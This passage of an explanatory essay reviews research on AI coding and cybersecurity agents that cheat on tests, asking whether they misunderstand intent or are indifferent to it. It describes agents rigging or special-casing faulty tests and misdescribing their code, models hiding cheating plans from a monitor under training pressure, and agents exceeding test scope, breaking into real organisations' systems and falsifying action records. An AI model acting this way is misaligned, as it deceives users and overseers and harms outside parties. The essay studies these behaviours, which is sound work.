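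Even here, some agents may have cheated because they saw no acceptable way to finish. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a database tool from using outdated names for its settings, but the test had been altered to require the tool to prefer an outdated name. The model kept the old behaviour and explained that this preserved backward compatibility. An AI monitor accepted the explanation, but Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had misread the task or had understood it and invented an excuse.

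### What one added sentence can do

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a similar experiment with 20 small tasks. Each had a written description and five tests, one of which was wrong. For example, one description called for a palindrome checker that ignores punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The agents had to write each function to match its description and leave the test file alone. They were also told that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed.

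| Model | Runs with cheating | Cheating runs in which the agent clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

Two AI judges read the agents' reasoning and agreed that the agents had recognised the conflict in 97% of the cheating runs. But an agent can see that a test contradicts the description without knowing which one the user cares about. One agent decided that the tests must be "the source of truth" because it wasn't allowed to change them, which is a defensible guess.

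Ozer and Nti then told the agents that the description took priority, and that they should leave a faulty test failing and report it. None of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. In comparable runs without this guidance, the five models that cheated did so 88% of the time.

This looks like strong evidence of misunderstanding, but the new guidance did more than clarify what the user wanted. It also said that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome, which made it acceptable to fail. In addition, an explicit instruction sometimes stops models from doing things they must already have known were unwanted. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models a sales job in which they could reach a quota by recording invalid sales, such as a colleague's sale. Explicitly telling the models not to do this brought the rate close to zero, although it is hard to believe they had thought an employer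 wanted false records.

The agents' reports help to separate the two explanations, because an agent that believed it was doing what the user wanted would have little reason to hide its solution. In 98 of its 120 runs, Gemini 3.6 Flash recognised the conflict and then said nothing about it or misdescribed its code, which is hard to reconcile with an innocent mistake. Across all the cheating runs, the agent's reasoning called its own approach cheating, a hack or something similar in 34%, and considered whether a grader or reviewer would notice in 35%.

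Kimi K3 mentioned its special treatment of the faulty test in every cheating run, so it may have misjudged what the user wanted. However, a note that a human auditor would review every change reduced its cheating from 57 of 60 runs to 26 of 60. Kimi may have cheated less to avoid being caught, or because the note suggested that the user cared how it passed the tests.

Ozer and Nti also asked the models what they would do in imaginary dilemmas, such as whether to mark a failing test as skipped. Answering as themselves, the seven models chose the shortcut in one of 700 answers. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose it in 200 dilemmas, even when asked to imagine human impulses, but cheated in 86% of the coding runs. A model's opinion about shortcuts is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will take them, as we would expect from the genie argument. The comparison is imperfect because the dilemmas presented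 the shortcut as a choice, while in the coding tasks the agent had to recognise it unprompted.

Agents may also infer what people will accept from how other agents' work is treated. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents coding tasks with a faulty test and forbade them to cheat. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated anyway. In one experiment, agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they were told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 when they were not told this. When agents saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated.

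These agents may have misjudged how seriously to take the rule, since acceptance is some evidence that nobody minds. That explanation doesn't fit another experiment, in which an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that a teammate's code also gives agents a method that passes the test, which would explain why they copied rejected work. Claude Opus 5.5 again behaved differently, reporting the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

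### Shortcuts that the user might not mind

A shortcut can be harder to interpret when the task can also be done honestly. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build models that predict numbers or categories from tables of data. In one task, records from the same source, such as a user, appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could score well by averaging each user's earlier results, but this was useless for the new users in a hidden test. Across three tasks and seven models, judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking.

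The basic instructions told agents to get the best score and didn't mention new users. A shop predicting what its regular customers will spend would be right to use their past purchases, so taking this shortcut doesn't show that an agent misunderstood or ignored anything. A second version of the instructions is more informative because it warned against relying on such overlaps, yet the rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate was 73.3%, so the clean record of newer Claude models on contradictory tests may not extend to earlier models or other kinds of task.

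But the judges could call a run reward hacking because its solution did badly on the hidden test, even if the agent hadn't meant to exploit anything. Most agents noticed the shortcut, but that doesn't mean they thought it was illegitimate. DeepSeek V4 Pro described it as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its reward-hacking runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned its validity in 34.7% of its own and submitted the result anyway, which is better evidence of indifference.

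In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from Linux and two other large software projects. Gui had removed the published solutions and cut off the internet, but every model except Claude Opus 4.8 went looking for them instead of working out its own. The models searched the project's history first and then the rest of the computer. No model did this on two simple tasks, one of which was to correct an email address.

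Gui counts these searches as attempts to cheat. They are in a test of programming ability, but a developer who wants a bug fixed may welcome the official fix. The models' behaviour would then match the apparent purpose of the request and conflict only with the purpose of the test. However, some models kept searching after inferring that they were probably in a benchmark, which suggested that they were expected to solve the problem themselves.

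An agent may also fail a hidden test because it isn't skilled enough. *SpecBench* (2026) compares agents' results on visible tests and on hidden tests that combine the same features. Every leading agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden results grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the program. The paper uses this gap to measure reward hacking, but smaller models had larger gaps, and an honest programmer with limited skill would also do worse when features had to work together.

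Exploiting a specification doesn't require any understanding. Soares describes an evolutionary search that was supposed to design an oscillating circuit. It instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines. Researchers therefore need evidence beyond the exploit to show that a model acted deliberately.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that models playing games acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them, and dismissed legitimate alternatives. It also reports that models that had cheated once nearly always cheated again. The first finding is persuasive evidence that the models understood the rules. The second is weaker because, although repetition rules out chance, a model that had misunderstood the rules would also break them every time.

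### How training changes the rate

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, can make models exploit specifications more often. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after such training, mainly in mathematics and coding. Exploitation rose by between 32% and 170% in each pair. Averaged across the pairs, it rose by 301% in coding tasks and 43% in other tasks.

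Some of the increase reflects greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a complicated task to exploit it. The later models also wrote more often that they could score well without doing the work, though they may only have been writing down more of their reasoning. The researchers had no access to the training runs of the leading commercial models, so they couldn't tell whether those models had learned particular exploits or a general habit of pursuing the score.

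Gui favours the first explanation for the searches in software projects. Many training environments have accidentally contained the solution, so a model that found it would have received the full reward. The searching would then be a learned shortcut that continues after the solution has gone. This is plausible, but Gui observed only the finished models, not their training.

If this explanation is right, the genie story is misleading in one respect. The genie consults a goal that leaves out the user's intention, but a model with a learned shortcut may not consult a goal at all. It may search for the answer out of habit, the way a person reaches for a light switch that has been moved. Such a model could sincerely agree that the user wanted something else, and change its behaviour once a clear instruction interrupted the habit.

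Developers have tried several ways to reduce the behaviour in training, according to Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. They repair environments as models find exploits in them, and they give graders more detailed criteria. They also add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the instructions during training, so that the model learns to exploit when asked rather than by default.

Punishing what a monitor detects is riskier. Vaid cites experiments in which researchers rewarded models for reasoning that a monitor did not flag. Under strong pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing their plans in their reasoning. This training can destroy the evidence that would show whether a model misunderstood the programmer's intent or was indifferent to it.

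The differences between companies suggest that better training is possible. Besides the Claude results above, *Every Model Cheats* cites a benchmark on which the newest Claude models never used an exploit, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero used one in 13.9% of runs. Gui gave every model the same tools and instructions, so Claude Opus 4.8 presumably behaved differently from the others because of how their developers trained them. None of these experiments shows which part of the training was responsible.

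### Tasks pursued too far

In cybersecurity tests, agents have caused harm outside the test by pursuing their task too far. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had no cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. They were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

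Anthropic concluded that the models in these cases had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, so the cases were not simply misunderstandings caused by the false instructions. Still, a model that attacks what it believes to be a simulated company doesn't think it is hurting anyone, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal what the models had done.

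In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, which false instructions about the internet can't explain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test in which the model looked for a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

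Ozer and Nti describe a case with stronger evidence of deliberate wrongdoing. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to raise their scores. Investigators who examined about 1,300 transcripts found false records of the agents' actions in about 7% of them, and at least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts. Agents that try to falsify the record of their actions probably know that someone would object to those actions.

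Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the Claude incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models. The first, a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, is indifference. The second, motivated reasoning, falls between indifference and misunderstanding. The model does misjudge its situation, but it does so because the convenient conclusion lets it continue the task.

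Telling such a model the truth may not be enough, since it can discount the information. Asking what it believes may not expose the problem either, because its answer could be sincere. A heating agent that gained only from a steady 21 °C might never look closely at the movers, and could then honestly say it had no reason to think they were too hot.
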